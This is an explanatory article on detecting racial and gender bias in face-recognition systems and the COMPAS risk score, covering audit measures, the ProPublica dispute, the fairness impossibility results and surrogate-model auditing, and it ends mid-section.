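# Detecting racial and gender bias in image classifiers and risk scores with explanation and latent-space methods

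## What a bias audit has to show, and what explanations add

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it. A phone's photo app uses one to sort pictures into categories such as dogs, beaches and birthdays. A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a bad outcome is. Banks, for example, use credit scores to judge whether a borrower will repay. Both usually come from machine learning, in which developers give a program many past examples, such as captioned photographs or old loans and how they ended, and adjust its internal numbers until its answers fit those examples. The result is called a model. Because nobody wrote the model's rules down, there is no list to check for race or gender.

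Police forces use models to match faces, welfare offices use them to flag claims, and some US courts consult COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will offend again. A bias audit tests whether a system like these treats people differently by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or gender on which the system is not supposed to discriminate. "Treats people differently" covers several distinct findings, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

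### Disparity, dependence and encoding

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in a system's outputs or errors, whatever its cause. For example, there is a disparity if a bank using a risk score wrongly rejects more women than men.

Dependence is a claim about cause. The output depends on race if it changes when race, or a proxy for race, changes and the rest stays fixed. (A proxy is an input that is not the protected attribute but correlates with it, as postcode does with race.)

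A model encodes gender if someone can infer gender from the intermediate values it computes, whether or not its output depends on them.

These are easy to confuse. Finding that gender can be predicted from a model's internal numbers does not prove that the model discriminates, and finding that gender has no effect on the output does not prove that the model is fair. A small invented case shows why.

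A lender has 100 male and 100 female applicants. In each group 50 rent their homes, 50 own them, and 20 will default. All 20 of the men who will default are renters, and all 20 of the women are owners. (This is an odd town, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.) The lender also knows that 30 men and 30 women are overdrawn at the bank, including 15 of the future defaulters in each group. Here are three models the lender might use to flag people as high risk:

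| Rule | Repaying men wrongly flagged | Repaying women wrongly flagged | Does changing the recorded sex change the flag? | Do the internal numbers reveal sex? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone who rents | 30 of 80 | 50 of 80 | No | No |
| Flag men who rent and women who own | 30 of 80 | 30 of 80 | Yes | No |
| Compute sex, give it a weight of zero, flag everyone overdrawn | 15 of 80 | 15 of 80 | No | Yes |

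Flagging renters as likely to default produces a disparity in errors without using sex or a proxy for it. As many women rent as men, so renting does not indicate a person's sex. But renting is associated with default only among the men, so the errors fall more heavily on women.

The rule that flags men who rent and women who own depends on sex in every case, since changing "male" to "female" on any form reverses the flag. Yet its error rates are exactly the same for men and women. The only number the model computes, 1 for flagged and 0 for not flagged, is 1 for half the men and half the women, so it can't be used to infer anyone's sex.

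In the last rule sex sits in plain view inside the model and has no effect on anything.

In real models, these findings often occur together, but each needs different evidence. An auditor can measure a disparity from the model's outputs, group labels and, for errors, the true answers. Showing dependence requires an experiment or an adequate substitute. To find encoding, the auditor has to examine the model's internal representations.

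### Gender Shades, an audit by outputs alone

The best-known audit of an image system, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), studied disparity in three commercial gender classifiers, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Each classifier takes a photograph of a face and returns "male" or "female". Existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new one of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, each labeled by skin type and gender.

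The three products were 88 to 94 percent accurate overall, but their error rates differed sharply across combinations of skin type and gender. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8 percent (Microsoft), 34.5 percent (Face++) and 34.7 percent (IBM). For lighter-skinned men, no product's error rate exceeded 0.8 percent, and Microsoft's made no errors.

The audit found a large disparity with a method that is easy to repeat, but it could not show which feature of the images caused the errors. Besides skin tone, the darker-skinned women in the collection differ from the lighter-skinned men in hair length, make-up, jewellery, face shape and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether the gap arose because the African parliaments published worse photographs. They repeated the comparison using only the South African portraits, and the gap remained. They did not rule out the other explanations,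 so a company that wanted to fix its classifier would have known which groups it misclassified most often but would have had to guess the cause.

### Face recognition in 2026

Most of the current evidence concerns face recognition, which is closely related to image classification and estimates whether two photographs show the same person. It is used for verification, which compares one photograph with another, as at a passport gate, and for search, which compares one photograph with a database, as when police have a security camera still of someone they can't name. In both cases, the software computes a similarity score for each pair of photographs and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold that the system's owner chooses.

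The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a standing public test of face recognition algorithms, which has recorded real progress. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides by a NIST tester, describes adding a 2004 portrait of the presenter to a gallery of 12 million other people. Ten algorithms found the portrait when searching with other photographs of the presenter, including one in full profile. In August, *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported that the leading algorithms were converging on the established verification tests. By late September, the same trade reporter's headline was *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*.

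Grother showed that one verification algorithm, at a fixed threshold, falsely matches two different men aged 20 to 35 about once in 24,000 comparisons when both were born in Poland, and about once in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana, roughly fifteen times as often. In the slides, the false alarm rate for database searches is 1 in 16 for East Asian women and roughly 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

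A test that paired strangers at random would miss this difference because most of the pairs would be easy to tell apart. On the same chart, for example, a man born in Poland and a man born in Ghana falsely match about once in a million comparisons or less. For its summary table, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* therefore compares only people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

The same page separates two kinds of error that probably have different causes. Missed matches, where the software fails to connect two photographs of the same person, depend heavily on picture quality. Under-exposure of dark skin causes them, as does a camera at the wrong height for a very tall or short traveller. False match rates differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent. NIST suggests that too few examples of a group in the training data can cause this. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but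 an error table can't confirm it for any particular product.

British police use facial recognition to search the Police National Database with stills from security cameras, phones and social media. The software lists the most similar faces, and an operator verifies matches before passing them to investigators, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science office. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the algorithm. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that in what the laboratory's analysts called a "limited set of circumstances", the false alarm rate was 0.04 percent for white subjects (about 1 search in 2,500), 4.0 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for Black subjects (about 1 in 18).

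How much harm a biased face-recognition algorithm causes depends on the operator. The UK government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* says that police training and procedures protect the public from the bias, but the government still asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to inspect. There is some reason to doubt this safeguard, since Grother stresses that people are poor at comparing photographs of strangers. In the United States, FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests tied to mistaken face matches as of March 2026.

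Knowing about a disparity did not promptly lead to its removal, either. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, documents show that the bias had been known for over a year. Forces had successfully lobbied to keep the biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, reported that Essex Police stopped using live cameras that scan passers-by after academics found that the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than others. This disparity in outputs does not by itself establish that the extra matches were wrong, which is one reason the choice of measure matters so much.

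### Explanations and latent spaces

All of these tests stop at the output. Two families of methods go further.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method computes after training. The most common kind, a feature attribution, gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Say a lender's model awards 600 points on average and gives one applicant 540. An attribution might assign −45 to missed payments, −25 to postcode and +10 to income, which sum to the difference of −60. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) produces attributions that add up in this way. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) varies the inputs around a single case, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. For an image, the inputs are pixels or patches, and the attribution becomes a heat map in which the regions that contributed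 most are brightest. Post-hoc explanations also include surrogate models, which are simple, readable models trained to imitate the outputs of a complicated one.

An auditor would be most interested in the −25 for postcode, because it suggests that the score relies on a proxy for race. A table of error rates would not show this. The −25 gives the auditor something specific to test, but it is not proof, because the explanation is itself a calculation that rests on assumptions and can misdescribe the model.

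Face recognition is a useful example of a latent space. The software finds the face in a photograph and straightens it, then a neural network turns it into a list of numbers, called a template or embedding. The software compares two of these lists to calculate the similarity score. Training adjusts the network until two photographs of one person yield nearly the same list and photographs of different people yield lists further apart. The latent space is the space of all these lists. If each list had only two numbers, every photograph would be a dot on a sheet of paper, with similar faces close together. Real lists often have hundreds of numbers, too many to draw, but distance works the same way.

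Directions in the latent space can also have meaning. Subtracting the average list of numbers for people without glasses from the average list for people with glasses gives a direction. Adding it to the list for a person without glasses moves that list towards the region where the glasses-wearers are. Such a direction is called an attribute direction, and an auditor can look for one for skin tone or gender in the same way. Some models can also turn a list of numbers into a picture, and with those an auditor can move along a direction to generate a face that ideally differs in only one attribute.

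NIST attributes differences in false matches to similarity scores that are shifted for one group relative to another. For the Polish and Ghanaian figures, this means the network places Ghanaian men closer together in its latent space than Polish men, so a single threshold wrongly matches more pairs of different Ghanaian men. This doesn't explain why the disparity exists, but an auditor can start by examining those distances.

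### What the auditor can reach

Which of these methods an auditor can use depends mostly on what the system's owner hands over.

An auditor who has only past scores, such as a spreadsheet of people's recorded details, scores and later outcomes, can measure disparities. The auditor can also train a surrogate model on this data and see which inputs are needed to reproduce the scores. But the surrogate may compute the scores differently from the original model, so this is at best indirect evidence that the original depends on those inputs.

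An auditor who can query the system can test directly whether its output depends on a particular detail. They can submit the same application twice with only that detail changed, or two versions of a face, and see whether the output changes. LIME and the general form of SHAP also work with this level of access, since they need only the system's outputs for many inputs. *Gender Shades* had this kind of access, and so does NIST, which runs companies' algorithms as black boxes. Both used it to measure errors on photographs of real people. Because those people differ in many ways at once, the results show disparities between groups but can't establish that the output depends on race or gender.

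An auditor with access to the model itself can see its internal numbers and use the many heat-map methods that trace an output back through the network. The auditor can also use probes, which are small classifiers trained to read an attribute from those numbers. A successful probe shows that the model encodes the attribute. To learn whether the encoded attribute affects the outputs, the auditor can try ablation, which means removing or averaging out the part of the model that carries it and checking whether the outputs change.

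Owners tend to share the training data last, but an auditor needs it to find out whether a bias comes from the examples the model learned from. With the data, an auditor can check which groups are missing, inspect the labels, and, given enough computing power, retrain the model on altered data to see whether the bias goes away. Testing NIST's suggestion about under-represented groups would require this kind of check.

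Outsiders often get less than any of this. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias in the police database search only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* reported that the ICO published audits of five forces in August 2026, with 107 recommendations, and that it expects forces to check accuracy and reduce the risk of bias. The government has since promised legislation and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). William Webster, the surveillance camera commissioner, welcomed the plan in the Biometrics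 and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but argued that the oversight must come with powers of audit and inspection and noted that the details of those powers are still missing.

Whatever access auditors have to a system, they need to know which group each person belongs to, and records often lack this information. NIST's tests of database search use each person's recorded sex but approximate ethnicity by country of birth. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) had race labels only for its mugshots. For the other photographs, it used only people born in 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration, where country of birth is a reasonable proxy for ethnicity. A "West African" error rate therefore covers people born in a few West African countries and excludes, for example, a Black woman born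 in Leeds.

Collecting better labels raises legal questions. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin unless a listed exception applies. Gender is not among the restricted categories. The AI Act of 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems process restricted data if they strictly need them to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards.

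## Choosing a measure of bias: the dispute over COMPAS

In 2016, journalists and the company that sells the COMPAS risk score analyzed the same records from one Florida county. The journalists concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants, and the company concluded that it was not. Some of the disagreement was about technique, but most of it arose because the two sides measured bias differently.

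### The product and its uses

Northpointe, now equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Staff complete a 137-item questionnaire from official records and an interview, and the software turns the answers into scores on several scales, such as the risk of any new offense and the risk of a violent one. Race is not an input. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the 137 items are "needs factors" and only six are used in the risk assessment. The violent-offense scale uses a person's history of violence, history of noncompliance, problems with work or education, current age, and age at first arrest. The company publishes the factors in each scale but keeps their weights secret.

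COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10 within a reference population, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80 percent chance of reoffending. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, courts use risk scores like COMPAS at every stage of a criminal case, starting with bail. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) lets judges consider COMPAS at sentencing. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported that the scores must carry warnings about their limitations. equivant's *Risk Needs Assessments* also markets COMPAS to probation and parole agencies for planning supervision, along with a revised version, COMPAS-R, that adds up points in a way the company calls transparent.

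Jails also use COMPAS to decide where to house people. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, staff score everyone who stays long enough to need regular housing, normally within 72 hours, and the result is a recommendation of minimum, medium or maximum security. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft report for the jail, compared 40,170 bookings from April 2021 to December 2024 with disciplinary records. There was at least one infraction in 9.9 percent of minimum-security bookings, 16.6 percent of medium and 26.6 percent of maximum. Much of this difference arose because people in higher security stayed longer. Per 1,000 inmates held for 30 days, there were 235, 240 and 276 infractions, a much smaller difference. Severson supports keeping the tool as one part of the jail's classification system. The report gives results by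 age and sex but not by race.

### ProPublica's analysis

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method used by ProPublica, a US nonprofit newsroom. ProPublica chose Broward County, Florida, because it is large and the state has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office released scores from 2013 and 2014 for 18,610 people. The reporters kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, since the county uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release at that stage. They matched names and birth dates to court records up to April 1, 2016. In a sample of 400 cases, just under 4 percent of the matches were wrong. A person counted as reoffending if a new offense led to a jail booking within two years, excluding traffic tickets and missed court dates. In this dispute, "reoffended" therefore means "had a new arrest", and arrests are a flawed record of crime.

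The reporters treated any score of 5 or more as a flag, on the grounds that Northpointe's own guide says medium and high scores get more attention from supervision agencies. They had two-year outcomes for 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. These are the results for the two groups:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (the base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
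| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those flagged (positive predictive value) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| Reoffended, among those not flagged | 532 of 1,522 (35%) | 461 of 1,600 (29%) |

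ProPublica based its case on false positive and false negative rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely to have a low score than Black defendants who did. Counting only scores of 8 or more as a flag lowers the false positive rates to 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, but raises the ratio between them to about three. On the separate score for violent crime, the false positive rates were 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants.

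Black and white defendants in Broward also differed in age and criminal record, so ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, a formula that estimates the probability of a flag from several factors. The factors were race, sex, age band, number of prior offenses, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanor, and whether the person went on to reoffend. With the other factors held equal, Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a flag. The formula gives about an 18 percent chance of a flag for a white man between 25 and 45 who has no prior offenses, is charged with a felony, and does not reoffend, compared with about 26 percent for a Black man who is otherwise the same.

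This result suggests that COMPAS scores depend on race but doesn't establish it. Race can affect a score only through the inputs to COMPAS, and the regression leaves some of those out, such as age at first arrest. It also puts a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old in the same age band, even though age was the strongest predictor of a flag. If the Black defendants in that band were younger on average, some of the effect of age would show up as an effect of race. Later attempts to reconstruct the COMPAS formula depend largely on how it handles age.

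### The replies

equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company's main objection was that false positive and false negative rates take no account of the different base rates of the two groups. It proposed two other measures, predictive parity and what it called accuracy equity.

Predictive parity requires people flagged as high risk to reoffend at the same rate in every group. In ProPublica's own table, 63 percent of flagged Black defendants and 59 percent of flagged white defendants reoffended. Flags on white defendants were wrong slightly more often, so by this measure any bias in the score was against white defendants.

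Accuracy equity means that the score separates reoffenders from others equally well in each group. The usual statistic is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect separation.

In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, tested the same data and criticized ProPublica's work much more harshly than the company had. They argued that psychologists and educators have long had professional standards for testing whether an exam is biased, that ProPublica ignored them, and that a difference in average scores is not bias if it matches a difference in outcomes. Among 5,278 Black and white defendants, they found an AUC of 0.70 for Black defendants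 and 0.69 for white defendants. They also wrote that they were not advocating for COMPAS or endorsing risk scores at sentencing.

They then checked whether Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to be arrested again. Among those rated low risk, 35 percent of Black and 29 percent of white defendants were arrested again. For medium risk the figures were 56 and 53 percent, and for high risk 75 and 73 percent. In their regressions, the odds of a new arrest were 1.45 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants after adjusting for age and sex. Adding the COMPAS score lowered the ratio to 1.09, which was no longer statistically significant, so race added little to the prediction beyond the score.

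The second test is much stronger evidence than the first. An AUC computed within one group depends only on how the score ranks that group's members against each other. Adding two points to every Black defendant's score would not change the AUC for Black defendants, as long as no score was capped at 10. Comparing outcomes at the same score would reveal the shift, because Black defendants with a 7 would reoffend about as often as white defendants with a 5.

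Differences by sex show that the comparison can reveal real problems. In Broward, ProPublica estimated that 61.2 percent of men rated high reoffended within two years, but only 47.5 percent of women with the same rating. A judge who read "high" the same way for both would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which Broward did not use. In Bernalillo County, Severson found the opposite mismatch for jail misconduct. Women at medium security had 284 infractions per 1,000 inmates over 30 days and men had 230, even though the AUCs were nearly identical, at 0.588 for men and 0.581 for women.

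Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica tested pretrial defendants, although Northpointe had developed the scales for people on probation or parole. That is a fair point about the product, but Broward was using the scores on pretrial defendants, so an audit of Broward had to study them. Another objection was that combining medium and high scores creates a yes-or-no prediction that COMPAS never makes. When Flores and colleagues combined the two categories, the false positive rates were 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants. When they counted only high scores, the rates fell to 14 and 5 percent, but Black defendants still had the higher rate.

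Their criticism of ProPublica's test of whether the score predicted differently by race was stronger. ProPublica treated a p-value of 0.0578 as good evidence of a difference, but that misses the conventional cutoff of 0.05, even though the sample had over 10,000 people and even trivial differences often reach significance in samples that large.

### Why the measures conflict

So a flag meant roughly the same thing for both races, yet Black defendants who did not reoffend were flagged twice as often as white defendants who did not. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that these two facts are connected. The paper distinguishes calibration, where people with the same score reoffend equally often in every group, from predictive parity, where people scoring above a cutoff reoffend equally often in every group. It uses "error rate balance" to mean that false positive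 and false negative rates are equal across groups.

Calibration and predictive parity are closely related, but a score can have one without the other. In the Flores data, Black and white defendants with the same label, medium or high, reoffended at rates only two or three percentage points apart. When the two labels are combined, the gap grows to six points, with 65 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffending. The gap is wider because about 46 percent of the Black defendants in this combined group had a high score, compared with 32 percent of the white defendants.

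The link between predictive parity and error rates is an identity, meaning that it holds for any yes-or-no prediction in any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders who are not flagged, and FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged.

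For example, two groups of 1,000 people might differ only in their base rate, the share who reoffend. In both groups, 60 percent of flagged people reoffend (PPV = 0.6) and the score misses 40 percent of reoffenders (FNR = 0.4).

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged (reoffenders flagged ÷ 0.6) | 500 | 300 |
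| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Everyone who does not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 = about 17% |

A group with more reoffenders gets more flags, so if 40 percent of flags are wrong in both groups, it gets more wrong flags. Those wrong flags are also spread over fewer people who do not reoffend. Both effects raise the group's false positive rate.

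If the base rates differ, an imperfect score cannot have equal false positive rates, equal miss rates and equally reliable flags across groups. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 17 percent while keeping 60 percent of its flags correct, a court could flag only about 214 people in that group, and the score would miss 74 percent of the group's reoffenders instead of 40 percent. Alternatively, the court could accept flags that are more reliable in one group than in the other.

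The base rates in Broward were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If the white base rate is put into the identity and the other two figures for Black defendants are unchanged, their false positive rate falls from 45 to about 27 percent. The difference in base rates therefore accounts arithmetically for most of the gap between 45 and 23 percent. This calculation doesn't explain why the base rates differ or show whether new arrests measure the same behavior in both groups.

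Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that the problem remains even when the score is a probability with no cutoff. They considered three conditions: calibration in each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

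If a score is calibrated, the average score in a group equals the group's base rate p. Let x be the average score of people who reoffend and y the average score of those who do not. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y = p(1 − x + y). Suppose x and y are the same in two groups with different values of p. Since y is the same for both groups, p(1 − x + y) must be too, which is possible only if 1 − x + y = 0. Then y is 0 and x is 1, so every reoffender has a score of 100 percent and everyone else has a score of 0.

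Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Their result applies to a judge's estimates as much as to software. The lender in the earlier invented example could satisfy every measure at once by flagging overdrawn applicants, because equally many men and women defaulted.

The theorems show that a calibrated score must have some imbalance when base rates differ, but not that the gap in Broward was as small as it could have been. COMPAS may not have used the best available inputs, and a more accurate score might have had fewer false positives in both groups.

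### An error in the shared data

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by COMPAS screening date and found that the data file included people who should have been excluded. Nobody seems to have noticed the error for three years.

The court records ended on April 1, 2016, so a two-year follow-up was possible only for people scored by April 1, 2014. ProPublica applied that limit to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. For example, it kept a defendant scored in September 2014 who was arrested again in 2015, but dropped one scored the same month who had no new arrest, because the records did not cover two full years. As a result, the file contained 998 people scored after the limit, all of them reoffenders.

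Removing these 998 reoffenders lowers the overall two-year base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The base rate falls from 51 to 43 percent for Black defendants and from 39 to 30 percent for white defendants, so the groups still differ and the conflict between measures remains. ProPublica's central finding still holds after its mistake is corrected, because the error rates hardly change. The false positive rates stay the same because they are calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and all 998 did. The false negative rates barely change because the 998 had much the same scores as the other reoffenders.

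The figures that COMPAS's defenders preferred change more. The share of flagged people who reoffended drops from 63 to 55 percent for Black defendants and from 59 to 49 percent for white defendants, which widens the gap between the races from about four points to six. Barenstein points out that Northpointe and Flores and colleagues had both used ProPublica's file without spotting the problem.

### Choosing and stating a measure

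An auditor cannot determine the right measure by calculation. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and that the same score can be harmless in one use and harmful in another. The auditor should therefore first consider what happens to someone who is flagged.

If a flag brings a penalty, the false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who receive it. Chouldechova considers a simple policy with a short penalty for low scores and a long one for high scores. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average penalties is the difference between the long and short penalties, multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag in Broward meant 30 more days in jail, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend an average of 13.5 extra days there, compared with 7 for white defendants who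 would not have reoffended.

Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help, such as a place in a program meant to reduce reoffending. Being flagged is then a benefit, and the false negative rate matters more because it measures how often people who needed help did not get it. In the Broward data, white defendants had the higher false negative rate, so they would miss out on help more often.

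If a judge reads the score directly, calibration is essential, because without it the same score can mean different risks for different groups. But calibration alone is a weak test. Suppose every Black defendant in Broward were given a 51 percent risk and every white defendant a 39 percent risk. These scores would be calibrated, since they match each group's reoffending rate in ProPublica's data, even though they are based only on race.

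Error rates also have a weakness as a measure of bias, because a court can equalize them by using different cutoffs for Black and white defendants. On ProPublica's figures, a cutoff of 5 for white defendants and one somewhere between 5 and 8 for Black defendants would give both groups a false positive rate of roughly 23 percent. Two people with the same score could then be treated differently because of their race. Some people would accept that to spread the harm of mistakes more evenly, and others would call it discrimination. An auditor should say whether bias means unequal error rates or unequal treatment of people with the same score, and should report base rates next to the chosen measure so that readers can see how much of a gap those rates explain.

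Statistical parity, which requires the same share of each group to be flagged, may be the relevant measure for jobs or university admissions. Chouldechova sets it aside for predicting reoffending, where it is hard to justify, but notes that law or policy sometimes requires it in other settings.

Auditors should choose a measure of bias before they start work on explanations, because the same explanation can support opposite conclusions. Suppose an auditor uses an attribution method and finds that prior offenses raise Black defendants' scores more than any other factor. Someone worried about false positives would conclude that prior offenses are the source of the bias, while someone checking calibration would conclude that the score uses a good predictor. An auditor who has not chosen a measure can pick whichever conclusion is more convenient.

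The auditor also needs to specify the population, the outcome, the follow-up period, the cutoff and the groups, all of which caused trouble in Broward. A usable question for that county would be whether, among defendants scored before trial between January 2013 and April 1, 2014 who had no new arrest within two years, the same share of Black and white people scored 5 or more. The shares were 45 percent for Black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants. The auditor would still need to explain which inputs put so many of those Black defendants at 5 or above.

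## Auditing a secret risk score by modelling its outputs

The simplest way to find out which inputs raised those defendants' scores would be to enter invented defendants into COMPAS and change one answer at a time, but outside researchers can't do this. They have ProPublica's file from Broward County, which lists people's age, sex, race, charge, criminal record and COMPAS scores, and whether they were arrested again. Two teams used these records to try to reconstruct the formula, and they reached different conclusions about race.

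### Distill-and-Compare

In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained two readable models on the same people. The surrogate predicts a person's COMPAS score from their recorded details, and the outcome model uses the same details to predict whether they will be arrested again. If an input raises the surrogate's estimate much more than the outcome model's, COMPAS may be overstating the risk associated with that input.

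Both models are additive, which means that every input has its own curve and a prediction is the sum of the curves' values:

prediction = h₀ + h₁(age) + h₂(prior offenses) + h₃(race) + …

h₀ is a starting value, and training sets the shape of each curve. For example, a surrogate might start everyone at 4.5, add 1.5 for being 22, add 0.8 for three prior offenses and subtract 0.3 for a misdemeanor charge, which gives an estimate of 6.5. An additive model can have an age curve that falls steeply at 20 and hardly at all at 50, which a formula with one fixed weight per input can't represent. An auditor can see the whole estimated effect of age on one graph.

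The researchers first checked that the score rises steadily with the real risk of a new arrest, because otherwise the two sets of curves would be on different scales. COMPAS passed this check. They then fitted the surrogate to the real scores by minimizing the average squared error, fitted the outcome model to the real outcomes, and subtracted one model's curves from the other's. To separate real differences from noise, they refitted both models on many random subsets of the data and calculated a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference at each value of each input. If the interval excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation. But each interval covers a single value, such as age 50, so an auditor who checks dozens of ages should expect a few false alarms.

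Tan and colleagues included race as an input to both models, even though COMPAS doesn't use it. A flat race curve in the surrogate would mean that Black and white defendants with the same recorded details get about the same score, and any departure from flat would be a difference that those details can't account for.

Tests of the method used scores with known inputs. One score estimates whether someone stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The surrogate recovered those weights exactly and gave every other input a weight of zero.

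The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The city had released 16 inputs and said the score used only eight of them. The surrogate's curves were flat for the other eight, which included race and sex. The outcome model's curves for those eight weren't flat, so the police had left out information that would have improved the prediction. The results are encouraging, but the data in both tests seem to have contained every important input, while the Broward file is far from containing every important input to COMPAS.

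### What the comparison found for COMPAS

The surrogate and the outcome model agreed closely on prior offenses and on ages 20 to 70, but differed for people over 70 and for 18- and 19-year-olds. The surrogate predicted low scores for 18- and 19-year-olds, although their risk of a new arrest appeared to be the highest of any age. Tan writes in *Interpretable Approaches to Detect Bias in Black-Box Models* that the team hadn't suspected a problem with either age group. Looking at every curve instead of testing only race can reveal such unexpected problems.

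However, these groups are small. The data included fewer than 7,000 people with known outcomes, of whom about 3 percent were between 18 and 20 and 0.5 percent (at most 35 people) were over 70. Tan and colleagues also suggest that the COMPAS formula may be too simple to capture how being young interacts with a person's sex or the seriousness of the charge.

The surrogate rated women as riskier than their outcomes justified and men as less risky, which fits ProPublica's finding that women rated "high" reoffended less often than men with the same rating. It also gave Black defendants higher scores, and white defendants lower scores, than the outcome model supported. Flores and colleagues found similar rearrest rates among Black and white defendants with the same score. The two findings are compatible because Tan and colleagues compared people with the same recorded details, who can have very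 different scores. Tan and colleagues also warn that the outcomes themselves may reflect discrimination against Black people.

The race result would be strong evidence if the file held everything COMPAS uses, so the researchers designed a test for missing inputs. Suppose COMPAS uses answers about drug problems, which also help to predict arrest, but the file omits them. The surrogate will then mispredict the scores of people with drug problems, the outcome model will mispredict their risk, and the two models will tend to make their largest errors on the same people. The correlation between the two sets of errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS, which is weak but clearly above zero, and close to zero for the other scores in the study.

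The surrogate also imitated COMPAS poorly. Its typical error was about two points on COMPAS's ten-point scale, enough to confuse a "low" 4 with a "medium" 6. A plain weighted sum did nearly as well, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can fit complicated patterns, did no better. Adding 3,000 people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and with just 1,000 people in total it was still 2.1. Since neither a more flexible model nor a larger sample reduced the error much, the file most likely lacks information that COMPAS uses.

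### Recovering the age term

The company's guide for practitioners gives the violent-offense score as a weighted sum of five factors but omits the weights. Only age and age at first arrest have a minus sign. Taken literally, the formula means that each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount.

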